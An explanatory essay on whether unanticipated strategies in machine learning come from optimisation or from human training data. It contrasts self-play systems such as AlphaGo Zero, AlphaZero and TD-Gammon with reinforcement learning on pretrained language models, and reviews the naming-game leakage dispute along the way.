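# Unanticipated Strategies from Reinforcement Learning Without Human Data, Compared with Reinforcement Learning on Language Models

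## What emergence means here, and the objection from training data

In machine learning, emergent behaviour is, roughly, behaviour that nobody set out to teach the system. The term covers very different cases. PaLM, a large language model from Google, translates between English and dozens of other languages, although Google never deliberately gave it translations to learn from. A program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns a board game by playing against itself, without human games to copy, may settle on an opening that none of its designers had in mind.

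PaLM had plenty of translations to learn from, although its ability to translate can seem as unexplained as the game program's opening. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training text and found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, spread over all 44 languages they studied. The game program cannot have learned its opening this way, because its training contained no human games.

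### How the two kinds of system learn

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts according to a *policy*, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Its actions earn a *reward*, a number computed from the outcome, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to higher reward become more probable. This does not require examples of good play. In *self-play*, the learner's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself, so they improve as it does. Reinforcement learning from scratch starts from random parameters and uses no human demonstrations, which are records of people doing the task or parts of it.

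Language models start from human text. In *pretraining*, a developer adjusts a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of writing. The resulting *base model* is also a policy, in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so developers can then train it with rewards. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes answers to problems and an automatic check scores them, for instance by running a test suite on a program or comparing a final number with the known answer. Training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. A model that has gone through both stages is a mixed case, because it had already learned from much of what people have written about the task before it received any reward.

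### Three uses of "emergent"

In *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) identify at least four definitions of "emergent properties" in the research literature. One covers any property that the model learned from its pretraining data. They describe this as the opposite of a property that the model shows without explicit training, and suggest calling it "learned" instead. The remaining definitions can be grouped into three ideas.

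One sense of emergence is that developers did not explicitly train for the behaviour. A recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and the skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This account covers the tasks Anthropic chose, but not what the pretraining text contained about security.

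Another meaning of emergence is that nobody anticipated the behaviour. Such a claim needs to specify who did not anticipate it, because a strategy that surprises a program's designers may be familiar to a professional player. Unanticipated behaviour often was not explicitly trained either, but one can occur without the other. Rogers and Luccioni mention that ChatGPT can produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves. A developer who did not know how many chess transcripts the web contains might be astonished by this, even though the model learned the skill from its training data. Conversely, the designers of a self-play program may fully expect it to find good openings without having trained it towards any particular one.

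The last idea is sudden appearance with scale. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real, since some become smooth curves under a more continuous measure than all-or-nothing scoring. Even a real jump wouldn't show where an ability came from. As Rogers and Luccioni point out, if the large and the small model both trained on data resembling the test, the large one should do better because it has more capacity to learn that data. Missing training and missing anticipation therefore matter for the question of where a strategy came from, and sudden appearance can be set aside.

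### The objection as an argument

The training-data objection is the reply that a model's apparently untrained behaviour was in fact demonstrated somewhere in its training data. Rogers and Luccioni's case for taking it seriously can be laid out in steps:

1. To call a behaviour untrained is to claim that nothing in the training data could have been its basis.
2. Learning from data is the ordinary way in which language models acquire abilities, so anyone making that claim has to rule it out.
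3. Nobody has ruled it out. Companies do not disclose the data behind their commercial models, and even for open models there is no developed method for relating a given output to the evidence in the text.
4. So nobody has established that a language model has any untrained ability.

In *A sanity check on emergent properties*, the abstract of a talk, Rogers concludes that the existence of such properties has not been shown and that the methodology for showing it is missing. This is a claim about the burden of proof. It does not entail the stronger claim that every surprising behaviour was copied, which needs its own evidence.

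Rogers and Luccioni argue that writing new tests is not enough to answer this objection, because a test can be new to its author and still closely resemble something in the corpus. They cite a study of three popular question-answering benchmarks in which about 30% of the test items had near-duplicates in the training sets, which were far smaller than a language model's corpus. Some material is also impossible to search for. They note that OpenAI's models could have trained on the tricky test cases that researchers had typed in.

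Premise 3 is the one that research can challenge, and the PaLM study partly did so. Only 0.34% of the training passages contained a translated sentence pair, which casual inspection could easily miss. Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller versions of PaLM without the pairs they had detected. For widely used languages, a model with 1 billion parameters lost 7.4 points of BLEU (a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations) when translating into English without examples in the prompt. At 8 billion parameters, the loss was around 2 to 3 points in several conditions. The pairs clearly helped, though they helped the larger model less. How much less is hard to say, because the search could not detect translations shorter than a sentence, so those remained in the training data.

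So a method exists for at least some skills, but it requires access to the training corpus and the compute to retrain, and few studies use it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on rules in the style of invented languages. It included OLMo partly because that model's training data is public, so others could check for overlap. The paper acknowledges that verifying that the rules were absent from training corpora would be a substantial research project in itself.

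Premise 1 has a different kind of weakness, because "could have been its basis" is vague. In slides for an earlier version of the talk, Rogers (2023) asked when translation into French would count as emergent. Would the corpus have to lack parallel texts, translated word lists, or any French at all? Unless the critic picks an answer, the objection applies to almost any behaviour, since some text somewhere will resemble it. To make the objection testable, the critic has to say what would count as a demonstration of emergence.

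### The naming-game dispute

A dispute in 2025 applied the objection to a particular result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model, play a naming game. At each step, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained its own last five interactions and described a game with one partner, but did not mention a group. With each of the four models tested, the group came to share a single letter.

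"Emergent" has a further sense here, borrowed from the study of complex systems, in which purely local interactions produce order across a whole population. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so no training took place, and the points were text in a prompt rather than a reward that changed the policy.

With only the letters Q and M available, agents based on Llama 3.1 showed no significant preference on their first move, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups leaned towards M as their convention. The researchers also planted agents that always used the other letter. Enough of these agents could switch the group's convention, though the share needed ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter.

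Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first was that after a match, the simulation's rules cut an agent's options down to the matched word, so later agreement on it is trivial. The second was that the agents may have been replaying published findings from their training data. To test this, they showed 14 language models a description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that play would converge globally, though many did. They argued that disguising the letters would not help, because the structure of the game would still be recognizable, and they saw no general way to rule out the problem without strict control over the training data.

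In an abstract posted in May 2025, Barrie and Törnberg claimed that leakage explains the results better than real coordination does. Their July text makes the more careful claim of observational equivalence, meaning that recall and real coordination would produce the same observations. Only the July claim follows from their test, because a model that can name a game when asked has the relevant knowledge but may or may not use it when playing.

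Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. On the mechanical point, they noted that different pairs first agree on different words, so sticking to a successful word can delay agreement across the group. On leakage, they asked the models whether they faced one player or a population. The models always answered one player, whereas most of the naming-game literature concerns large groups. An agent also cannot learn from the literature which letter will win. Finally, a group replaying a script should keep its convention once it has one, but committed minorities overturned conventions, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned theirs without a committed minority.

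This is a good answer to the objection that the models had memorised the *outcome*, but a much weaker answer to the more modest objection that text taught them a local habit of repeating a choice after a match and switching after a mismatch. In the original data, Llama 3.1 agents kept a successful letter 99.4% of the time after their first interaction and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. According to the reply, prior knowledge might supply such a habit, and this is not a problem. That can be true if the claim is only about what happens when many agents with that habit meet, but it doesn't explain where the habit came from.

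A later experiment shows how easily outcomes can mislead. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game on 12 open models. At first, all agents received the same ten names in the same order, whereas the 2024 study had shuffled its lists. In five of the models, each of the first twenty interactions was a match, which looked like pure recall. Once each agent got its own ordering, these five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention. The shared order had hidden this negotiation, because with it the models met the test for a convention at 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Whether a model could name the experiment also predicted none of the behaviour that Bin Tareaf measured.

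The same study found a case in which memorized human behaviour does seem to explain the result. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejecting normally earns nothing, and people tend to refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting earned 40 points. One of the twelve models moved its threshold to match. Another, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing points by following the human pattern. The objection can therefore hold for some behaviours and not others, and testing it for a particular behaviour requires changing the game.

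### What a contrast case can show

All of these experiments used models whose pretraining text could have included the relevant research. Reinforcement learning from scratch removes that possibility. If a learner with no human demonstrations finds an unanticipated strategy, it did not copy the strategy from people, and the search for reward was enough to produce it under those conditions. One clear case refutes the claim that learning systems only reproduce what people have shown them.

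It does not settle what happened in a language model. An electrical fault can start a fire in a building with no gas supply, but that does not tell an investigator what burned down a house that had both. Write *B* for the behaviour, *O* for the hypothesis that optimisation produced it and *D* for the hypothesis that demonstrations did. By Bayes' rule,

P(O | B) / P(D | B) = [P(B | O) / P(B | D)] × [P(O) / P(D)].

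The contrast case shows that P(B | O) can be well above zero, at least for a game-playing learner. It gives no information about P(B | D), which may be close to one if the corpus is full of examples. The formula also treats the two causes as competing explanations, but in a mixed case both may contribute, with pretraining supplying the pieces and reward selecting a combination of them.

It is also hard to transfer conclusions from self-play to RLVR, because a self-play program starts from random moves, while RLVR starts from a model of human writing. RLVR can only reinforce answers which that model sometimes produces, so the human demonstrations it learned from affect which answers can be reinforced. This holds even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model without first training it on worked solutions, but the base model had already learned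 from human text, the largest source of demonstrations.

Rogers and Luccioni argued that computation can generate new knowledge in chess and Go, whereas a language model's new knowledge has to come from sources that people made, so computation can't take the model beyond its data. They wrote this before RLVR became common. An automatic check can confirm that an answer is correct even if no one has written that answer before, which weakens their premise but doesn't overturn it. To find out how far a given model has gone beyond its training text, researchers need evidence from language models rather than games. They can get it by checking whether the behaviour was present before reinforcement learning began, or by training a model on data whose contents they know.

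## Listing what a learner receives when it has no human examples

A self-play program can serve as a contrast to reinforcement learning on language models only if it had no human demonstrations, so the first step is to list everything people supplied to it. This is practical for game-playing programs because their developers have published the training procedures in enough detail to check each input. The best-documented examples, both DeepMind programs from 2017, are AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go, and AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

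AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had human examples. One of its neural networks first learned to predict the moves of expert players and then improved through reinforcement learning. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no expert games and started from random play, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

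### The network and the tree search

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position *s* and returns two outputs, (**p**, *v*) = f_θ(*s*). The vector **p** gives a probability for each possible move, and the number *v*, between −1 and 1, estimates whether the player to move will win. The network's adjustable parameters, θ, start at random values.

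The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, which is the root of the tree. For each move *a* from a position *s*, the tree stores a visit count N(s, a), an average value Q(s, a) and a prior probability P(s, a), which comes from the network. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Starting at the root, follow the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a) at each position, until the path reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
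2. Run the network on that position to get its value *v* and the priors for the moves that lead on from it.
3. Go back along the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each Q to the average of all the evaluations found beyond that move.

The term U is a bonus for moves that the search has not explored much:

U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Σ_b N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all moves from the position, and c_puct is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. The bonus is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as the search visits that move more often, so the choice of move depends increasingly on Q.

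AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations for each move, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. It then converted the visit counts at the root into search probabilities **π**, with each move's probability proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ was 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, so the program chose moves in proportion to their visits. After that, τ was close to zero, so the program played the most-visited move.

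### Learning from self-play

At the end of each self-play game, the rules determined the winner, and the program stored each position together with its search probabilities and the final result. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

- *z* is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw.
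- *v* is the network's estimate of that result, so the first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner.
- **π** holds the search probabilities and **p** the network's own move probabilities. The second term is smallest when the two match.
- ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Its weight *c*, set to 10⁻⁴, discourages large parameters and so reduces overfitting.

The second term transfers what the search finds into the network. Suppose the search gives a move a probability of 0.3 and the network gives it 0.0001. That move adds −0.3 × ln(0.0001), or about 2.8, to the loss. It would add only about 0.4 if the network also gave it 0.3, so training pushes the network's probability up sharply.

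The move targets come from the program's own search and the value targets from the rules, so none of them come from human games.

### Why the search improves on the network

The network quickly estimates move probabilities from a single position, while the search examines positions that could follow. Suppose the network gives probability 0.7 to a capture that loses to a clever reply. Many early simulations will follow the capture. Once some of them reach the reply, the network's evaluations are low for the player who captured, so the capture's average value falls and later simulations go to other moves. The search ends up giving the capture a probability below 0.7, and training moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search. The next search starts from better move probabilities, so it wastes fewer simulations.

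*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search improves the policy by concentrating visits on high-value moves, provided that the value estimates are accurate enough. At the start of training they are not, because the network is random. But even random games have winners, so the network can begin to learn which positions tend to lead to wins. The search can also reach finished games, which the rules score exactly.

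Search is not guaranteed to improve the policy. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero may fail to improve its policy when it runs few simulations. A later variant, Gumbel MuZero, has a proof of improvement, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls unusual for this kind of search. For AlphaGo Zero, the evidence is empirical and comes from a tournament. A longer-trained version scored 5,185 Elo with search, while the same network without search scored 3,055, slightly below the first version of AlphaGo. A 200-point Elo gap means winning about 75% of games.

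### How an improbable move gets tried

If the search relied only on the network's priors, it could miss a good move with a very low prior. Consider a simplified case in which move A has a prior of 0.6 and an average value that stays at 0.2, move B has a prior of 0.0001, and all other moves are ignored. An untried move starts with a value of 0, so B gets its first simulation only when its exploration bonus exceeds A's value and bonus combined. With c_puct at 1.25, that takes about 2.6 million simulations, far more than the 1,600 available.

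The AlphaGo Zero paper does not give a value for c_puct. The figure of 1.25 comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which reports using AlphaZero's constants for board games. In its formula, a second constant, 19,652, makes the multiplier grow with the number of visits, but only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

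To make such discoveries possible, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root of each search:

P(s, a) = (1 − ε)·p_a + ε·η_a, with η ~ Dir(0.03) and ε = 0.25

The noise values η come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With a parameter as small as 0.03, most of the total goes to a few moves, which differ each time. If B's noise value is 0.2, its new prior is 0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.05. The favourite's prior drops to 0.45 if its noise value is close to 0. B now gets its first simulation after 25 others.

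Such draws are rare for any single move, but a whole training run includes many of them. On an empty board, a given move receives noise of 0.2 or more in roughly one search in a thousand. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, so each first move would have received this much noise about 5,000 times.

If the network rates the position after B at 0.5, the next simulations also go to B, its search probability rises, and training raises its prior. If the rating is −0.3 and stays there, B gets its second simulation only after about 290 have passed, and only about four of the 1,600 in total.

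This is usually desirable because most moves that noise promotes are bad, but a good move can look bad at first. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, noticed this problem in informal tests of KataGo, a Go program built on the same method. Wu guaranteed a minimum number of simulations to any root move that had received at least one. The minimum is about nine for a move with a prior of 0.05 in a search of 800 simulations. KataGo then removes the extra visits from the training target unless the search found the move to be good. Without these two changes, KataGo needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength.

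The noise therefore gives every legal move a chance of being tried, but does not ensure that the program finds every good one. RLVR can only reinforce answers that the language model already produces, and it usually has no equivalent of this noise.

### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues listed the domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) does the same for AlphaZero. The most important item on both lists is the rules. They give the search an exact simulator, which works out the position after each hypothetical move, lists the legal moves and scores finished games. The developers trained with a precise version of Go's scoring rules because the usual human rules are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. They also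 ended any Go game that reached 722 moves.

People also decided how to present the board. AlphaGo Zero receives 17 grids of 19 × 19 points. Eight mark the current player's stones in the last eight positions, eight mark the opponent's, and one gives the colour to play. For chess, AlphaZero receives 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares, including counters for repeated positions and indicators of whether castling is still legal. It also outputs a stack of grids, which covers 4,672 possible moves. Using a plain list of moves instead gave almost the same final result, though training was slightly slower.

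The networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same 3 × 3-point filters everywhere on the board, so a network that learns a pattern in one corner can also recognize it in the others. This design suits Go, whose rules are the same everywhere, better than chess, where a pawn's moves depend on its rank and a queen can cross the whole board.

AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. The developers added all eight versions of each position to the training data, and the search evaluated a randomly chosen version. Chess lacks this symmetry, so AlphaZero dropped the technique for all its games, including Go. AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. This suggests using the symmetry was not essential, although the two programs also differed in other ways, such as how often they updated the network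 used for self-play.

Finally, people chose the settings. For AlphaGo Zero, they used an automatic optimiser to tune the search for strength in self-play. AlphaZero's developers used the same settings for all three games, except for the noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. Its Dirichlet parameter was 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

AlphaGo Zero lacks some of the human knowledge that earlier programs relied on. It has neither AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features nor the standard rule that stops Go programs from filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive.

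### Marcus's innateness argument

The AlphaGo Zero list covers only what someone would need to replace to make the program learn a different game. It therefore leaves out the tree search itself. Cognitive scientist Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected to DeepMind's description of the program as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. (The paper calls the AlphaGo programs "AlphaStar" collectively, a name that DeepMind later gave to an unrelated StarCraft program.)

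Marcus describes cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge, and only a minimal learning algorithm. AlphaGo Zero has much more, because its programmers built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board structure, the rules and the use of symmetry. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no built-in rules or tree search. Marcus assumes that the Atari program could not have reached the same level at Go, and infers that AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because of its additional structure. He therefore sees AlphaGo Zero as an example of the value of building in the right things.

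This inventory is accurate, and most of it matches the developers' own lists. Whether it refutes the "blank slate" description depends on what the phrase means. Philosopher Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues that Marcus defines a blank slate too strictly. A mind with no structure at all could not learn anything, and influential empiricists such as Locke and Hume never claimed otherwise. They denied that the mind needs innate ideas or theories, but this leaves room for general abilities to learn.

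Later work tests some of Marcus's claims about how much built-in structure matters. MuZero, described by Schrittwieser and colleagues, replaces the rules inside its search with a learned model of how positions change. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari games, although Marcus had expected that a system able to handle both kinds of game would need more innate machinery than either existing program. But the experiment removed only part of the human contribution, because MuZero still received the legal moves at the root and the real results of games, and it kept the convolutional layers and the tree search.

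The search does seem to matter. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with a standard method without search, the system learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower final score. This supports Marcus, at least for that game.

The evidence on convolution is less clear. Marcus would have been "astonished" to see a Go program do as well with comparable training time but without convolution or something similar. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained transformers, which lack convolution, on self-play chess games. Without search, their small model reached an Elo rating of 2,105, compared with 1,620 for AlphaZero's network, and used about an eighth of the computation per move. However, they did not match training time, they studied chess rather than Go, and they chose a position encoding suited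 to the chessboard. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) found that better input features helped an AlphaZero-style program more than switching to transformers did. Convolution may be replaceable, but human design choices still affect performance.

Wu gave KataGo several features that encode human knowledge of Go, and found that removing them, together with two minor optimisations, increased the training needed to reach a given strength by a factor of about 1.55.

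Marcus accepts that AlphaGo Zero needed no library of human games. His argument is about the machinery that did the learning, so none of this supports the training-data objection. Rules, filters and search procedures limit which strategies a program can represent and how easily it finds them, but they contain no record of anyone playing well, and the rules of Go allow terrible play as much as brilliant play.

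In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture as the self-play network on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional moves in a test set, while the self-play network predicted 49.0%. Yet the self-play program defeated the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. The architecture alone therefore cannot have determined how the programs played.

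Built-in structure can still influence what a program learns, and when. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in its training. These are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn them early. The program's small filters may be part of the reason, though the paper does not test this.

Handcrafted features need more care because some of them nearly state a strategy. KataGo's inputs mark stones that a player could capture in a ladder and moves that would catch the opponent in one. If KataGo plays ladders well, this is weak evidence that self-play alone can discover them, even though the program never saw a human game. An investigator therefore has to check whether any item in the inventory states or directly rewards the strategy being studied.

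### Comparing nine systems

The same list applies to other systems, including language models. The training-data objection concerns human demonstrations. Features may supply part of a strategy, as with ladders. Human-written tasks determine what the learner practises, and a sequence of problems can lead it towards a method without demonstrating that method. The source of reward matters because people can also build their preferences into the score.

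AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, is an example of this last possibility. Besides learning from replays of human games, it received extra reward during training for following the order in which human players had constructed buildings and units. A human-like opening from AlphaStar could therefore come from the replays or from this reward.

A system with "Zero" in its name may still have learned from human data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero, in which a language model writes its own coding problems, both start from models pretrained on human text. In this respect they and AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in the formal language Lean, resemble AlphaGo Lee more than AlphaGo Zero. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned without human demonstrations, as AlphaGo Zero did.

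| System | Human demonstrations | Human features | Human-written tasks | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | None | Raw board at first; handcrafted features in later versions | Rules of backgammon | Game result |
| AlphaGo Lee | Expert Go games | Handcrafted Go features | Rules of Go | Game result |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Board grid and symmetries | Rules of Go | Game result |
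| AlphaZero | None | Board grid and rule information, such as castling rights | Rules of chess, shogi or Go | Game result |
| AlphaStar | Replays of human games | Structured game data and summaries of human strategies | StarCraft II matches | Match result, plus extra reward for following human build orders |
| Hide-and-seek agents | None | Positions and other properties of visible objects | Simulated arena with movable objects | Whether any hider is in a seeker's view |
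| AlphaProof | Pretraining text and human-written Lean proofs | Lean's language and library | Human problems, translated into Lean by a model | Lean's check of the proof |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretraining text | Prompt template that asks for reasoning before the answer | Mathematics, coding and other problems | Automatic checks of the answer and its format |
| Absolute Zero | Pretraining text | Three task types defined by the developers | None beyond a trivial starting example; the model writes the problems | Running the code, plus reward for posing problems of suitable difficulty |

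## Checking a strategy against the human record

To establish whether a learner's strategy was new, an investigator has to compare it with what people had already played, written or taught. An inventory of inputs can show that the learner had nothing to copy, but a program that never saw a human game may still settle on a move that every club player knows. Learning from human games doesn't rule out novelty either, since a program trained that way may surprise a world champion.

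### Moves that surprised experts

An early example comes from backgammon, in which players race their checkers around a board of 24 points according to dice rolls. An opponent who lands on a lone checker hits it, sending it back to the far end. For about 30 years, nearly all experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This play, called slotting, risks a hit for the chance to build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon, which learned by self-play, rated slotting below splitting, which moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point.

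*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how this preference spread. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published the program's analysis in a backgammon magazine in 1992. A few top players tried the split, others followed after it had some success in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

The published analysis was a rollout, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. TD-Gammon itself played the rollouts, so an error in its evaluations could have affected both its choice of move and the test of that choice. The tournament results are more independent, although Tesauro, who wrote the program, gives no figures for them.

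The split was a simple, legal alternative that experts had passed over, so TD-Gammon's contribution was to evaluate it differently. A more striking case comes from the final match of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double 4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended moving a different pair of checkers, which gained almost a tenth of a point per game according to its rollout. For comparison, Robertie estimated that the first numbered version of TD-Gammon would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players.

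People gave TD-Gammon some relevant knowledge. All its numbered versions used handcrafted features, and Tesauro's examples of such features include the probability of being hit, which is the main risk of slotting. But human experts also knew about this risk and still slotted. The program was given the feature as an input and learned through self-play how much weight to put on it.

The best-known surprise of this kind is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call it an exceptionally strong, novel idea that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

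Move 37 is a mixed case because AlphaGo first learned from human games. AlphaGo may have used patterns from those games to judge the resulting position, and nobody can tell from the move alone what came from human play and what came from self-play.

### Training the same network on human games

Training similar programs with and without human games is one way to separate the two contributions. Silver and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero's network. The version trained on human games predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

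The result leaves other explanations open, because the two networks had different objectives as well as different data. The human-trained network learned to put all its probability on the move the person had played, even if it was a blunder, while the self-play network learned to match the output of a search for winning moves. The human games also came mostly from amateurs on the KGS Go server, and a network that imitated amateurs perfectly would play like one, apart from any improvement from the tree search.

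The developers also gave the human-trained network's predictions of the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight in the training loss, to avoid overfitting. This could have weakened the program, because its search relies on those predictions. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but the paper's table of results shows the opposite, with a mean squared error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-play network. Some of the gap in playing strength may therefore come from worse evaluation of positions rather than from human-like strategy.

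TD-Gammon had already provided a similar comparison between a program that learned to imitate experts and one that learned to predict who would win. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games with the help of handcrafted features. A TD-Gammon network given only the raw board roughly equalled Neurogammon after 200,000 games of self-play, and TD-Gammon networks that had Neurogammon's features far surpassed Neurogammon.

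AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same objective as AlphaGo Zero. It used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search, but learned from human games before it turned to self-play. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

This makes it hard to attribute AlphaGo Zero's strength to human games. It does not show that human games made AlphaGo Master weaker, because AlphaGo Master also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts (quick simulated games used to evaluate positions). A clean test would change only the starting network and keep the features, search and amount of self-play the same.

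A program can win by playing familiar moves more accurately, so these match results don't measure how new the winning strategies were. The first choice of AlphaGo Zero's self-play network matched the professional's move in 49.0% of the test positions. Many positions have one obvious move, which must account for some of this overlap. The larger network matched professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%, so the stronger program was no further from human play on this measure.

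### Rediscovering human knowledge

In Go, joseki are standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board. Silver and colleagues recorded when five joseki common in professional play first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run. A sequence could first appear by chance during exploration, so they also plotted how often each one occurred over time.

AlphaGo Zero's most frequent corner sequences changed during training. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has begun to claim. Professionals often play this sequence too, so the program had rediscovered human knowledge, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation.

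AlphaGo Zero's play developed partly as a human player's does. After 3 hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive. But it learned ladders, which human beginners learn early, only much later. A learner can evidently reach the same knowledge as people without learning it in the same order.

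AlphaZero gave similar results in chess. In their paper on it, Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 most common human openings, each played in more than 100,000 games in an online database. AlphaZero had found all 12 on its own and played each frequently at some point in self-play.

Because this test started from a list of human openings, it shows how much of the list AlphaZero found. It doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's opening play was human. Named openings can also be short enough to play by chance. The English Opening is a single pawn move, 1. c4, which a random player would choose one time in 20. Frequent play during training is better evidence than a single appearance, because it shows that the program came to prefer these moves over other legal moves.

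In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network's internal activations as well as its moves. They used *probes*, simple linear models trained to predict a human-defined quantity, such as king safety, from the activations. If a probe predicts the quantity well in positions it has not seen, the activations contain information about it. The researchers took many of their definitions from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with handwritten evaluation rules, and added 116 of their own.

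Over a million training steps, chess knowledge appeared in a fairly clear order:

- Between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the network learned that material matters, meaning the number and value of the pieces. The values it implicitly gave to pieces were close to the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.
- From about 32,000 steps, king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) also began to predict its evaluations.
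- Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it rapidly adopted standard opening moves, which it then refined over hundreds of thousands of steps.

Part of this order probably comes from chess itself, because a good opening brings small advantages that a network can't use until it roughly knows what the pieces are worth. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a coauthor, reached a similar view from samples of games between successive versions of the network, before seeing the other results. The version at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions, while the one at 32,000 understood material well but underestimated attacks on the king.

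The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* reports that the paper compares AlphaZero's burst of opening knowledge to emergent abilities in large language models. AlphaZero trained without any human data, so a sudden improvement during training is not a sign that a model has seen human examples.

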